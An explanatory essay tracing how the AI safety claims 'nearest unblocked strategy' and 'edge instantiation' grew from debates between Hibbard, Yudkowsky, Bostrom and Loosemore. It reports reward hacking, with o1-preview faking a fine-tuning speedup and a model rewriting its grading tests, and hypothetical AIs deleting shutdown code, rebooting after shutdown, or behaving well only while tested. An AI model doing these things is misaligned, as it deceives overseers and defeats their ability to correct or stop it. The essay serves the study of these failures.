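# Nearest unblocked strategy and edge instantiation: how two general claims about optimizers grew out of rebutted AI safety proposals, and whether they can be tested

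## Two general claims about optimizers and the proposals behind them

Nearest unblocked strategy and edge instantiation are two general claims in AI safety about how optimizers behave. An optimizer is a system or process that searches for the option scoring highest on some measure, such as a chess program looking for a move or the training procedure that shapes a language model. Starting in 2015, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and others put the claims in general form on Arbital, a wiki-style website with many pages on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what their designers intend. The claims grew out of more than a decade of exchanges in which someone proposed a goal for a safe AI and a critic described how a capable machine could meet that goal with terrible results.

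A hypothetical case in Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, which Yudkowsky and others borrowed from "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", illustrates both claims. Someone tells an AI to add water to a cauldron, with about four buckets in mind. The AI floods the workplace, which also keeps the cauldron full, because some step of its search ranked flooding above pouring four buckets and shutting down. Suppose the designer foresees this and forbids the AI to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. The AI then stays under the limit by building helper machines, which build more helpers, and the room still floods.

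Edge instantiation is the claim that the highest-scoring way to meet a stated goal tends to be an extreme case that the people who set the goal did not mean, as the flood was. Nearest unblocked strategy is the claim that when designers block one bad strategy, an optimizer will adopt a very similar one that the block does not cover, as when the helpers did the flooding.

### Utility functions, proxies and rich domains

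A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote one for the cauldron in a 2017 talk at Google, which MIRI published in edited form as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. The score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Because the outcome of an action is rarely certain, the machine ranks actions by expected utility, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. With Soares's function, a plan's expected utility is the probability that the cauldron ends up full.

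No outcome can score more than 1 on this goal, but that doesn't limit the effort an optimizer will put into it, because no plan is certain to score 1. In the Arbital version, pouring the water and stopping gives a 99.9% chance of success, while building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one of them breaks down or something removes the water, gives 99.99%. An optimizer that ranks plans by expected utility therefore picks the helpers, however small the difference.

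Soares also pointed to what the function leaves out. A person's own scoring of the outcomes might include −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000,000 for a death and +0.2 if the result is funny, along with more terms than anyone could write down. Adding the flooding term alone reverses the order of the two plans. If the helpers are sure to flood the room, their plan now scores 0.9999 − 10, or about −9, against 0.999 for the four buckets. Soares quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's general statement of the problem, that optimizing an objective that depends on only *k* of *n* variables will often set the others to extreme values. This happens often rather than always because a neglected variable goes to an extreme only when moving it raises the objective's score. Extra water makes it more certain that the cauldron is full, but repainting the buckets doesn't, so the optimizer has no reason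 to do it.

The 1-or-0 function is a proxy, a measure that the robot optimizes in place of what its designers want. A proxy can agree with the designers' wishes across everything a weak machine can do. Yudkowsky made this point about the same cauldron in a 2016 talk at Stanford, available as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. He said the function would have led to the right outcome if the robot could only have chosen between a full cauldron and an empty one. The problem came from additional options. An optimizer's strategy space is the set of all options it can consider, and it grows as the optimizer becomes more capable. A proxy that did well in early tests can therefore fail later, even though nobody has changed it.

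Both claims concern rich domains, settings with too many relevant options for anyone to list and check them all. The entry *rich domain* adds the condition that the known rules of the setting do not let people prove some outcome to be unreachable. Tic-tac-toe on paper is not rich, because a designer who forbids a program to play in the center can check every position and confirm that no other square serves the same purpose. Chess between two people in a room is rich, because a player can win in ways that no list of forbidden chess moves would cover. Yudkowsky and others list several in Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, including annoying the opponent, bribing the opponent with candy, swapping pieces when the opponent looks away, and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated.

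### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

Developers train modern language models, in part by reinforcement learning, rather than writing out a utility function for them to maximize. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The program or model that decides whether an output earns reward is called the verifier. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the main kinds of verifier: a model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, another AI system acting as judge, and a mechanical check, such as tests that code must pass.

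All of these are proxies. For example, passing tests is a proxy for working code, and user ratings are a proxy for helpful conversation (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a MIRI report). An exploit is a way of scoring well on the proxy without doing the intended task, and reward hacking is finding and using an exploit. Wang and colleagues write *r\** for the true objective and *r̃* for the proxy reward, and define reward hacking as occurring when optimization shifts a model toward outputs that maximize *r̃* while *r\** gets worse. By that definition, a model whose scores rise faster than the quality of its work is not yet reward hacking, as long as the work is still improving.

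METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, produced a clear example when it asked models to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing its behavior. Fine-tuning gives an existing model some further training. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, OpenAI's o1-preview failed a few times to speed up the script, then changed it to copy a reference model and add random noise to the copy's weights, the numbers that determine what a model does. The output resembled a fine-tuned model, but no fine-tuning had taken place.

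Exploits can also take hold during training. In the coding experiments of *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model could rewrite the tests that graded it, and it tried to do so without being prompted. Its first attempts failed, and it went back to solving the problems legitimately for a while. Then it started rewriting the tests again, this time successfully.

These examples involve two optimizers. The training procedure searches over versions of the model, and the trained model may itself search over plans while it works on a task. A general claim about optimizers could be true of one and false of the other.

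### Patches and patch-style proposals

A patch is a change meant to prevent one observed or foreseen bad behavior. It may be a prohibition, like the 50-kilogram rule, an added test, or a penalty term, which the designer subtracts from the score when the behavior occurs.

In his Stanford talk, Yudkowsky added a penalty term to the cauldron example. The robot now scores 1 − *Impact* if the cauldron is full and 0 − *Impact* if it is empty, where *Impact* measures how much the robot has changed the rest of the world. One way to define *Impact* is to count the items in the robot's model of the world that an action disturbs. This works while the model is crude. Once the robot learns about gravity, however, every movement disturbs every particle that its influence can ever reach, so all actions carry the same penalty and the penalty no longer affects which one the robot chooses.

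One could instead measure how far each variable in the model ends up from where it would have been had the robot done nothing, and add up the distances. Under this rule, a robot that cures a patient's cancer has a reason to make sure the patient dies anyway, to keep the death statistics as they would have been. And in a chaotic system such as the weather, any disturbance may change everything within a year, so the robot might have little reason to avoid rearranging the atmosphere, since the molecules would end up elsewhere anyway. Penalties in current training carry a milder form of the same risk. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that each component developers add to a reward gives the model something new to exploit.

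Critics call a proposal naive, or patch-style, when it starts from a goal in ordinary words and gains an exception each time somebody points out a problem. The goal might be to fill a cauldron, to make people happy or, in an early suggestion by the researcher Bill Hibbard, to make people smile. Yudkowsky and others give a compact specimen in Arbital's *Patch resistance*:

- A designer writes a shutdown function into an AI. The AI, which can modify itself, deletes the function because it achieves its goals better if it keeps running.
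- The designer subtracts a million points for deleting or obstructing the function. The AI adds code that reboots it after the shutdown is complete.
- The designer subtracts a million points for operating after a shutdown. The AI builds an outside agent that carries on the work while the AI itself is off.

They call a difficulty patch-resistant if most simple solutions only make it reappear somewhere else. They add that such a problem may still have a solution.

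How much a patch covers depends on how the system generalizes from it. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids breaking white vases, the robot breaks a blue one, and the owner's list of forbidden colors grows. Armstrong suggests having the robot treat the list as a set of examples and infer the general rule, which is to leave vases alone. Current training is closer to this than to the list. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how developers can place a model in "honeypots", situations where it would be tempting to act unethically, and train away the failures they find. Such corrections may or may not carry over to situations the developers never tried. Stories of endless patches mostly assume a machine that takes each patch literally.

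### From failed proposals to general claims

A critic can rebut a proposal by describing one bad outcome that satisfies the goal as its author stated it, but this shows only that the one proposal fails. Edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategy are claims about proposals nobody has made yet, and a list of past failures, however long, cannot establish them on its own. The failed proposals may share a weakness that later ones lack, and critics choose which proposals to answer, so the list may not be representative.

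Engineers who repair AI benchmarks face a similar problem. They usually accept a repair once the recorded exploit stops working and a correct solution still passes. This shows that one route to the protected information is closed, but *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) warns that another may still be open.

Yudkowsky and others did rely partly on the list. They saw several proposed fixes for edge instantiation each fail, and took this as a sign that the problem is hard to fix. But they also offered a reason: many separate stages of a machine's reasoning may rank options and favor the top of the ranking. For example, a machine might accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.999. Flooding the room and using four buckets would both qualify, and the machine may choose the flood because a subroutine that suggests plans was conserving disk space. If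 correct, this kind of reason also applies to proposals nobody has seen. Supporting the general claims therefore requires either a sound argument about how optimizers work or evidence from cases that weren't selected because they failed. Three verdicts are possible, depending on what such arguments and evidence show.

The two claims might be true by definition. If a designer removes the best option from a list, an optimizer necessarily takes the best of those that remain, which may or may not resemble the old choice. The top-scoring option is necessarily extreme in its score, but it may not be extreme in other respects. Rogero calls a related claim, that successful cheating during training strengthens the tendency to cheat, "almost tautologically true". Evidence cannot count against the two claims if "near" means whatever follows a patch and "extreme" means whatever people dislike. They can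 be tested only if someone fixes a measure of nearness and of extremeness before looking at the results.

The two claims might be true only of certain designs. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, took this view in a comment on Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. He largely agreed with the argument but read it as a case against particular approaches, such as an AI that pursues an explicit, directly defined goal. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximize one thing with an ad hoc penalty for bad ways of getting it, because such a design looks doomed. Yudkowsky replied that they might disagree over whether advanced agents will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space", which he expected them to do.

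A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why corrigibility is hard and important* went further, arguing that the problems in MIRI's older materials hardly matter for the behavior of agents built on language models. The comment was mainly about corrigibility, an AI's acceptance of correction and shutdown. Reward hacking is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the model that rewrote its own tests was a language model with no hand-written utility function.

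The claims might instead describe a real empirical regularity. In that case, new exploits would appear after patches (recurrence) across many kinds of optimizer in rich domains, and they would resemble the old exploits more often than expected by chance. Harder optimization would also select stranger instances of a goal, by a measure chosen in advance. A regularity can have exceptions and hold only at some rate, and it can weaken when patches generalize well. One claim could also hold without the other. For example, a coding model that can no longer edit its tests might edit the program that runs them, which is a close substitute for the blocked exploit but not an especially extreme one.

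## 2001 to 2014: early proposals and how they were rebutted

### Hibbard's proposal

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, proposed making intelligent machines safe by giving them emotions instead of rules. By emotions he meant built-in values that reinforce some behaviors and discourage others. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) rejected the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. He argued that laws are always ambiguous, and he was concerned about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in whatever laws governed it.

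In this design, engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines as innate values. A complex machine would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy. It would also learn to predict future happiness and treat the predictions as values, perhaps along with measures such as health and wealth.

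Hibbard foresaw some of the ways this could go wrong. In two cases he imagined a bad way for the machine to score well and changed the goal to remove it. If the machine's values were reduced to a single number, such as average happiness, it might be reinforced for causing the deaths of unhappy people, so he suggested that it value each person as a mother values each of her children. A machine that valued human company might force itself on people, so he suggested that it value people's desire to be with it.

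### Drugs and mannequins

Yudkowsky attacked the proposal in May 2003 on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence. The goal, as he quoted it, was happiness in human expressions, voices and body language "as trained by human behavior experts". He wrote that the machine could satisfy this goal by dosing people with a drug he called "euphoride" or by replacing them with quintillions of tiny mannequins. He added that the goal would seem to work for as long as the machine lacked the power to replace people or calculated that it would lose a fight.

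The drug changes real people, so a recognizer that classifies them as happy humans may be correct, whereas the mannequins score only if the recognizer mistakes them for happy humans. Most of the argument over the next few years was about mannequins and similar objects.

Hibbard (2003) replied the next day that Yudkowsky had described a stimulus-response loop, not an intelligent mind. In his view, intelligence consists of a model of the world that predicts how behavior will affect one's values in the long term. A mind with such a model would come to equate human happiness with a loving family, enough food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He compared it to a baby, who first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles and later connects these simple values to a rich understanding of her. Hibbard said he loved the sound of happiness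 in his wife's voice but had never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

A baby does develop values that go beyond the signals it started with. In Hibbard's machine, however, the hard-wired recognizer still supplies the reinforcement, and a better model of the world only helps the machine predict the recognizer's output. If mannequins produced higher readings, a machine that modeled family life perfectly would also predict that. Hibbard assumed that the richer values would replace the simple ones, but nobody in 2003 had a machine on which to test this.

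He also complained that Yudkowsky's argument would work against any "grounded" definition of values, meaning one that ties a word such as happiness to things a machine can observe, and so would leave a designer with nothing to build. But if the argument was sound, its breadth was a reason to take it seriously, because it also applied to proposals that nobody had yet made.

### Smiley faces

The dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He quoted Hibbard's two steps and asked whether a neural network trained to recognize smiling faces would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling face. If so, he asked whether a superintelligence that took its values from that network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

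Hibbard (2006) made three objections. First, Yudkowsky had followed the quotation with a story about an army neural network, but Hibbard had never specified that kind of algorithm. Second, by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build recognizers more accurate than people, and these would not mistake a molecular smiley for a person. Third, Hibbard had since changed the proposal. He put the second objection more sharply on a public web page, *Reply to AIRisk*, writing that Yudkowsky assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one.

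Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the machine is the code, with no separate intelligence inside it to read the recognizer's code and reject it if it looks wrong. To call the machine "fooled" is to judge its stupidity by how far it departs from what the programmers wanted, and a neural network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same photographs, could depart just as far. Training would not correct the mistake in time either. A young machine can't make molecular smileys, so nobody can label one "not a smile". By the time it can make them, there are so many that they outweigh the programmers' frowns.

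Six days later Yudkowsky distinguished discriminating from classifying. Any computer can discriminate between two photographs by checking whether their pixels differ. To classify them, it has to decide which ones belong in a category, and the pictures alone don't determine that. He illustrated this by reversing the army story, in which a network meant to detect tanks had learned to detect cloudy weather. If the programmers had wanted a weather detector and had used the same photographs and labels, a network that learned to detect tanks would have seemed like the stupid one.

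Hibbard replied that people constantly rely on agreement about how to classify things. He argued that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn their consensus, and that people clearly agree that a molecular smiley is not a human being. He had already accepted Yudkowsky's phrase "classify in the same way humans do" as better wording than his own "recognize", but they still disagreed about whether reinforcement would make a machine classify that way.

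### The amendment

Hibbard had already changed the design in a 2004 conference paper so that the recognizer would keep learning. One part of the machine would learn to tell who is human and who is happy, and would earn reward when those it already counted as human agreed with its judgments. Another part would learn how to act, and would earn reward when people were happy by the first part's standard. Hibbard thought this was safer than a fixed recognizer because intelligent machines would change the world, and perhaps people too.

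The amendment lets people correct the recognizer when something new appears. Someone could look at the first molecular smiley and say that it isn't a happy person. That helps only if the machine shows people the first one before making many more. The design is also circular, because the recognizer determines whose agreement counts. If it ever classified an artificial object as human, the object's "agreement" would train the recognizer further.

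Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two versions. He wrote that the machine in the amended design could build tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!", just as the machine in the original could build smileys.

Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to criticize a stronger version of his proposal, which had six conditions. Under three of them, the machine would count a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it gained nothing by killing unhappy people; combine people's happiness in a way that gave it no reason to raise or lower the population; and give unhappiness more weight than happiness. The other three concerned how well it recognized and modeled people. Yudkowsky compared all this to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Some of the conditions rule out particular bad outcomes, but none stops the machine from producing the evidence of happiness in some other way.

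### Two arguments in "Magical Categories"

In August 2008 Yudkowsky consolidated his side of the dispute in an essay, *Magical Categories*. It contains two separate arguments, and answering one does not answer the other.

The first is that training examples do not determine a concept. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that learns from a small dataset, with three smiles as positive examples and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car as negative examples. The machine becomes superintelligent and is given a second, unlabeled dataset: one new smile, two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories (molecule-scale factories) and two molecular smiley faces. The programmers want it to accept only the new smile. But a rule that also accepts both molecular smileys can fit every training example equally well. The first dataset is compatible with all 2,048 ways of sorting the eleven new items into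 two groups.

Larger datasets don't remove the difficulty. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept accepts or rejects each image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labeled image rules out half of the remaining concepts, so a million labels only reduce the exponent from 2^65,536 to 2^65,536 minus a million. In practice, the learner narrows the choice through its inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some concepts over others. The programmers need that bias to favor the concept they had in mind.

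This proves that labels alone are not enough, but not that a machine will choose the wrong concept. The same arithmetic applies to learning what a cat is, and learners can still pick out cats in photographs they have never seen. Yudkowsky therefore needed a reason to think smiles, or happiness, would be harder to learn. He said that people draw the boundaries of such concepts according to what they value, and sometimes have to make a new moral judgment for a new kind of case. For example, pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off life support is murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support. How often real learners go wrong in this way is an open question, and later critics have drawn on what trained models learned.

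The second argument starts from the assumption that Hibbard's machine has a perfect concept of a smile, one that covers exactly the facial expressions he would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to work well. Once it is superintelligent and has its own molecular factories, pleasing people is no longer the way to get the most smiles, so it wires people's faces into permanent smiles and makes copies of them. Better training data would not help, because the machine already classifies smiles correctly and the problem is its goal of maximizing them.

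The second argument works against Hibbard's actual goal only when the example is a machine that changes people until they meet the standard. He wanted happiness, which the machine would read from voices and body language as well as faces. A wall of detached smiling faces would not fit a perfect concept of happiness, but the drug from 2003 might well fit it, since drugged people may really be happy.

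A commenter on the essay added that if a machine values smiles in proportion to their number, the few it gets by pleasing its programmers are worth almost nothing compared with the number it could make later by copying faces. Once the machine could work this out, its main reason for behaving well would be to keep the programmers from interfering, so good behavior during testing would be poor evidence that its values were sound.

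Yudkowsky rejected the 2004 amendment again in the essay. He wrote that even if it worked as Hibbard intended, the machine would mass-produce things it classified as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, because hydrogen atoms are easy to make. He called the underlying problem "unpatchable" but not unsolvable, and gave "no bandaids" as a general principle. He left the deeper solutions for another occasion. The principle was based on his analysis of learning from examples and on one proposal with one amendment.

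### The tank story

Yudkowsky introduced the first argument with a story about the army. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then sorts another 100 photographs without a mistake. The Pentagon runs its own tests and finds the network does no better than chance. The researchers took the tank photographs on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones instead of detecting tanks.

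Yudkowsky said that he had never found an original source for the tank story and that it might not be true, and it probably isn't. Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* documents versions going back to 1992 and two related anecdotes from the 1960s. Depending on the version, the network detects the weather, the time of day, or a difference in how the film was developed. In one version, it has to tell American tanks from Russian ones. The blog post *Detecting Tanks* reproduces a version printed in 1992 that already describes the story as a legend.

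Gwern's best guess is that the tank story began with a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Fredkin recalled hearing a talk about a network that detected tanks, and suggesting from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. According to Gwern, the original researchers had built their dataset in a way that avoided this problem.

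Networks can certainly learn the wrong feature. Gwern mentions a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture, although its makers had deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice. Yudkowsky's first argument doesn't need the tank story, because he can make the same point with the two datasets. But the story had seemed to show a real system failing in the way he described. Hibbard had cited real systems that succeeded, writing in 2006 that recent face recognition programs were doing a good job of identifying people in surveillance video. Recognizing people in ordinary footage is much easier than rejecting every object a superintelligence might build, and on that harder test both sides had only hypothetical cases and analogies.

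### Getting one's mother out of a burning building

Yudkowsky had rebutted a simpler goal in the same way in his November 2007 essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. His example was an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine. The user sets the probability that the device will undo each possible outcome. If it undoes an outcome, time resets and events run again, until the device leaves an outcome in place.

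If an outcome would normally happen with probability *p*, and the device triggers a reset after it with probability *r*, its chance of being the final outcome is proportional to *p*(1 − *r*). For a fair coin with a 99% chance of a reset after heads and a 1% chance after tails, heads gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.01 and tails a weight of 0.5 × 0.99, so the odds are 99 to 1 in favor of tails.

A man in a wheelchair wants to save his mother from a burning building. He shows the device her photograph and sets it so that the farther she gets from the center of the building, the lower the chance of a reset. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The device has a Regret Button, which makes a reset almost certain if he presses it, but a burning beam kills him before he can. He had ruled out futures in which he expressed regret, and a future in which he dies first meets that condition.

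Yudkowsky then patched the wish so that the device would almost always undo an outcome in which the building's materials scatter too widely. Now the mother falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. He imagined adding more clauses to forbid explosions, to forbid crumbling walls, and to stop the device from waiting until the fire is out and a rescue worker carries out the body. Eventually the wish would become a table of the man's judgments about every possible course of events. The man wanted his mother to go on living in good health, preferably without being terrified on the way out. He would have given up the family dog for that, but probably not another person. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains "an entire human morality".

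In the formula, a patch that raises *r* for explosions removes them and leaves the odds of all other outcomes unchanged relative to one another. The process then favors outcomes that were fairly likely to begin with and that also score well, whether or not they resemble an explosion. A fall from a window and a rescue by a firefighter both fit that description, and Yudkowsky gave no probabilities that would make the fall more likely than the rescue. He chose the bad endings to show that the wish permits them, which they do, but they don't show how often a real optimizer would arrive at them.

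### Bostrom's smiles

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "perverse instantiation" to cases where a superintelligence satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who defined it. His first example returned to smiling. A machine given the goal "make us smile" paralyzes people's facial muscles into permanent grins, because this produces more smiling than jokes or good news would.

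Bostrom then repaired the goal by forbidding direct interference with the facial muscles. The machine instead stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles, and people keep grinning. This method is physically close to the original because the machine intervenes one step earlier in the chain of causes that leads to a smile, and everything after that step is the same.

Bostrom then made a larger change, replacing the goal of producing outward expressions with the goal of making people happy. The machine now implants electrodes in the pleasure centers of their brains. It might do better still by copying their minds into computers and playing the same minute of bliss over and over. These results have less in common with the paralyzed faces, and they followed a change of goal rather than a ban on one way of reaching it. Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" both for these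 new extremes and for the near substitute that followed his earlier, narrow prohibition.

He also considered the objection that nobody meant this. The machine may understand that very well, he wrote, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. It would consider their intentions only where doing so helped it achieve that goal.

### Knowing what people meant

Hibbard had been making that protest since 2003, and Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College, developed it into a full argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He considered a machine that is supposed to make people happy and decides to put them all on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. He pointed out that if a person proposed this, others would question that person's sanity, yet the people who tell such stories call the machine superintelligent.

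Loosemore argued that the machine would have to contradict itself. Any machine as intelligent as its makers would know that some of its concepts are vague, that its probabilities can be wrong, and that it sometimes has to cut its reasoning short. If the programmers protested that they had not intended the drip, the machine would have strong evidence that its plan was a mistake. To go ahead anyway, it would have to treat its conclusion as certain while knowing that its conclusions are fallible. Loosemore called the assumption behind such stories the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. In a revised version posted in 2015, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he added that a machine that ignored such plain evidence would probably have done so throughout its development, and would never have become superintelligent.

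As a safeguard, Loosemore also proposed adding "checking code" that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they want. Yudkowsky had discussed something similar in 2011 and called it an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximize the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check before acting would rewire anyone's brain without checking first. He said Yudkowsky's example works only if the machine puts efficiency above every other instruction, and that a designer can give efficiency a lower priority.

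Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, had answered an earlier online version of Loosemore's argument in 2013. He granted that a superintelligence could understand human wishes, perhaps better than people do, but said that understanding them would not make it adopt them. He argued that programmers have to write the first version of the machine's goals before they or the machine can say exactly what people value. If they make a mistake, the machine will keep pursuing the mistaken goal even after it becomes intelligent enough to recognize the mistake. They also can't simply tell it to become good once it knows how, because they would have to code that instruction using whatever signs of goodness they could define at the time, and those signs could be wrong.

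A reader of Loosemore's 2015 text put this in terms of two measures. Suppose that programmers write a measure called B001, believing that it captures benevolence, and the machine later discovers that they would have preferred a different measure, B002. The reader asked why a machine built to maximize B001 would rewrite itself to maximize B002. Loosemore answered that this was the standard position, which his paper had already refuted. Another reply, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, added that the machine in these stories doesn't need to be certain of anything. It hears the programmers' protest, believes it, and carries on because the protest doesn't affect any of its goals.

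The reply does remove the contradiction. "The programmers didn't want this" is a fact about the programmers, and a machine can accept it without lowering its estimate of B001. The protest is evidence of an error only for a machine that is trying to do what the programmers want, and the dispute is about whether the machine is trying to do that.

This reply does not refute Loosemore's proposal for checking code, because the code would give the machine a reason to act on the protest. But he left much of the code undefined. Programmers would have to specify which actions need approval, and even a machine forbidden to touch anyone's brain could influence people through what it chose to tell them. They would also have to define free and informed approval, which looks about as hard to specify as happiness. Loosemore expected a machine to avoid these difficulties if it made decisions by satisfying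 a very large number of weak constraints together, as he thought human minds do. He cited about seven billion people as examples of such a system, but no artificial one had reached a human level of intelligence.

Bensinger assumed that people set the goal first and that the machine's understanding comes later. This fits a machine that starts out simple and improves itself faster than anyone can intervene. It fits less well if designers can pause once the machine has a good model of human wishes and use that model to define its goal before letting it act. Bensinger gave reasons to think this would be difficult, though not impossible; one was that what people mean may be no easier to pin down than what they value.

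### How Hibbard's position changed

By then Hibbard had published a design of that kind. In a September 2012 note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, he admitted that a machine built on his original idea would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited the general point to the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey. He still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken, and now called it moot. In effect, he had accepted that his idea could fail in the way the 2003 drug example illustrated, but not in the way the mannequin example did.

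The new design appeared in a 2012 conference paper, and Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) described it in more detail. One agent learns a model of the world, including the people in it, but takes no actions. A second agent acts, and gets its values by consulting the first agent's models of people. Hibbard still preferred learning to written rules, partly because people describe their own values badly. He cited experiments in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. Researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph, and many of the men happily explained why they had picked it.

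Let *z′* be a possible future, *h_d(z′)* what person *d* lives through in it, and *u_d(z′)* the values *d* would hold by then. Hibbard's first formula scores the future for that person as *u_d(z′)(h_d(z′))*. The book shows that this fails because the person whom the machine has changed rates the life the machine has provided. Hibbard replaced the formula with *u_d(z_m)(h_d(z′))*, where *z_m* is the world when the second agent is created, so the person as they are at that time rates the future life. The agent averages these ratings, each between 0 and 1, over everyone.

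Suppose that someone today would rate an ordinary good life at 0.8 and a permanently drugged one at 0.1, but would rate the drugged life at 1 after taking the drug. The first formula scores the drugged life at 1, above the ordinary life's 0.8, but the second scores it at only 0.1. Unlike a ban on a particular drug, the second formula removes the advantage the machine gained by changing people's standards. It therefore also rules out electrodes, brain surgery and any other way of changing people that they would object to beforehand, without Hibbard having to list them.

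The design still depends on the first agent learning accurate models of people. The second agent shows the modeled people a simulation of each future and records their ratings, so the ratings also depend on the accuracy of the simulation. Hibbard also had to add a rule for death, which gives a rating of 0 to anyone the model predicts will be dead when the rating takes place. This rule belatedly addressed the worry about killing unhappy people that he had raised in 2001.

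The 2012 paper won a safety prize from the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Hibbard (2019) compared it to Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, in which machines also learn human preferences from human behavior. He agreed with Russell's warning against using AI to reshape what people want, and called his own method for giving more weight to dissatisfied people "a hack".

### What the exchanges had shown by 2014

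In each case, the designer chose a proxy, such as a smile, a word of approval or distance from a fire, and the critic found a way for a powerful machine to produce it without the result the designer wanted. The repairs the critics considered failed in the same way. Both goals that designers wrote out and goals that machines were supposed to learn had this problem, which suggested that it was not specific to one algorithm.

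All of the machines were imaginary, however, and the critics had not chosen the proposals at random. Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2006 that his editors wanted him to name people who held the views he was attacking. Most of the similar mistakes he knew of had come up in conversation or on mailing lists, so he searched Hibbard's journal articles for a passage he could quote. When asked about his own long proposal, *Creating Friendly AI*, published in 2001, he could not offhand think of any positive suggestion in it that he still considered correct, and he said it was far easier to say what is wrong than what is right.

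Hibbard had asked in the same exchange for a general demonstration that reinforcement learning must lead to unfriendly machines. Yudkowsky insisted that his reasons were general, but he gave only an explanation and examples, not a theorem or a list of conditions. "No bandaids" did not specify which optimizers it covered, how many repairs had to fail before it counted as confirmed, or how the next failure would be related to the last. Bostrom defined perverse instantiation as a kind of failure but did not predict when it would happen. By the end of 2014, nobody had turned the pattern into a claim precise enough for an experiment to contradict.

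## From 2015: the claim that a blocked optimizer finds the closest alternative

Yudkowsky first tried to state such a claim in 2015, on an Arbital page then titled "Nearest unblocked neighbor". In the early text, he offered it as a hypothetical source of patch resistance. He added that an agent switches to a close substitute because the programmers have removed the options it ranked highest and a similar option ranked next, not because it has a hidden preference for the forbidden thing or is "secretly an evil genie".

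The revised Arbital article, which uses "strategy" in place of "neighbor", drops the word "hypothetical". It describes a foreseeable difficulty and lists the conditions under which to expect it. But its central claim is still only that when a penalty excludes option *X*, the next-best option "may be" a very similar *X′*.

### The happiness example

Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with a goal from the early proposals, human happiness. He grants that the AI's utility function applies to human brain states and is narrow enough not to reward building the smallest possible brains and filling them with pleasure. He also grants that the programmers can see the AI's plans before it carries them out and, for most of the example, can still edit its goals.

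At first the AI organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. This encourages the programmers to improve it and add computing power, and its plans begin to change.

| The AI's plan | Does a gain in capability come first? | The programmers' response |
|---|---|---|
| Give people heroin | Yes | Subtract 100 points whenever the AI administers heroin |
| Give people cocaine | Yes | Add penalties for cocaine, marijuana and other prohibited drugs |
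| Develop a new happiness drug that is not on the list | Yes | Penalize the AI for forcibly administering any psychoactive drug |
| Build a separate system to administer heroin | No | Extend the penalty to machines in general |
| Pay people to administer heroin | No | Penalize anyone's giving people happiness drugs without their consent |
| Run advertisements so that people take heroin voluntarily | No | Subtract 100 points for AIs persuading humans to use drugs |
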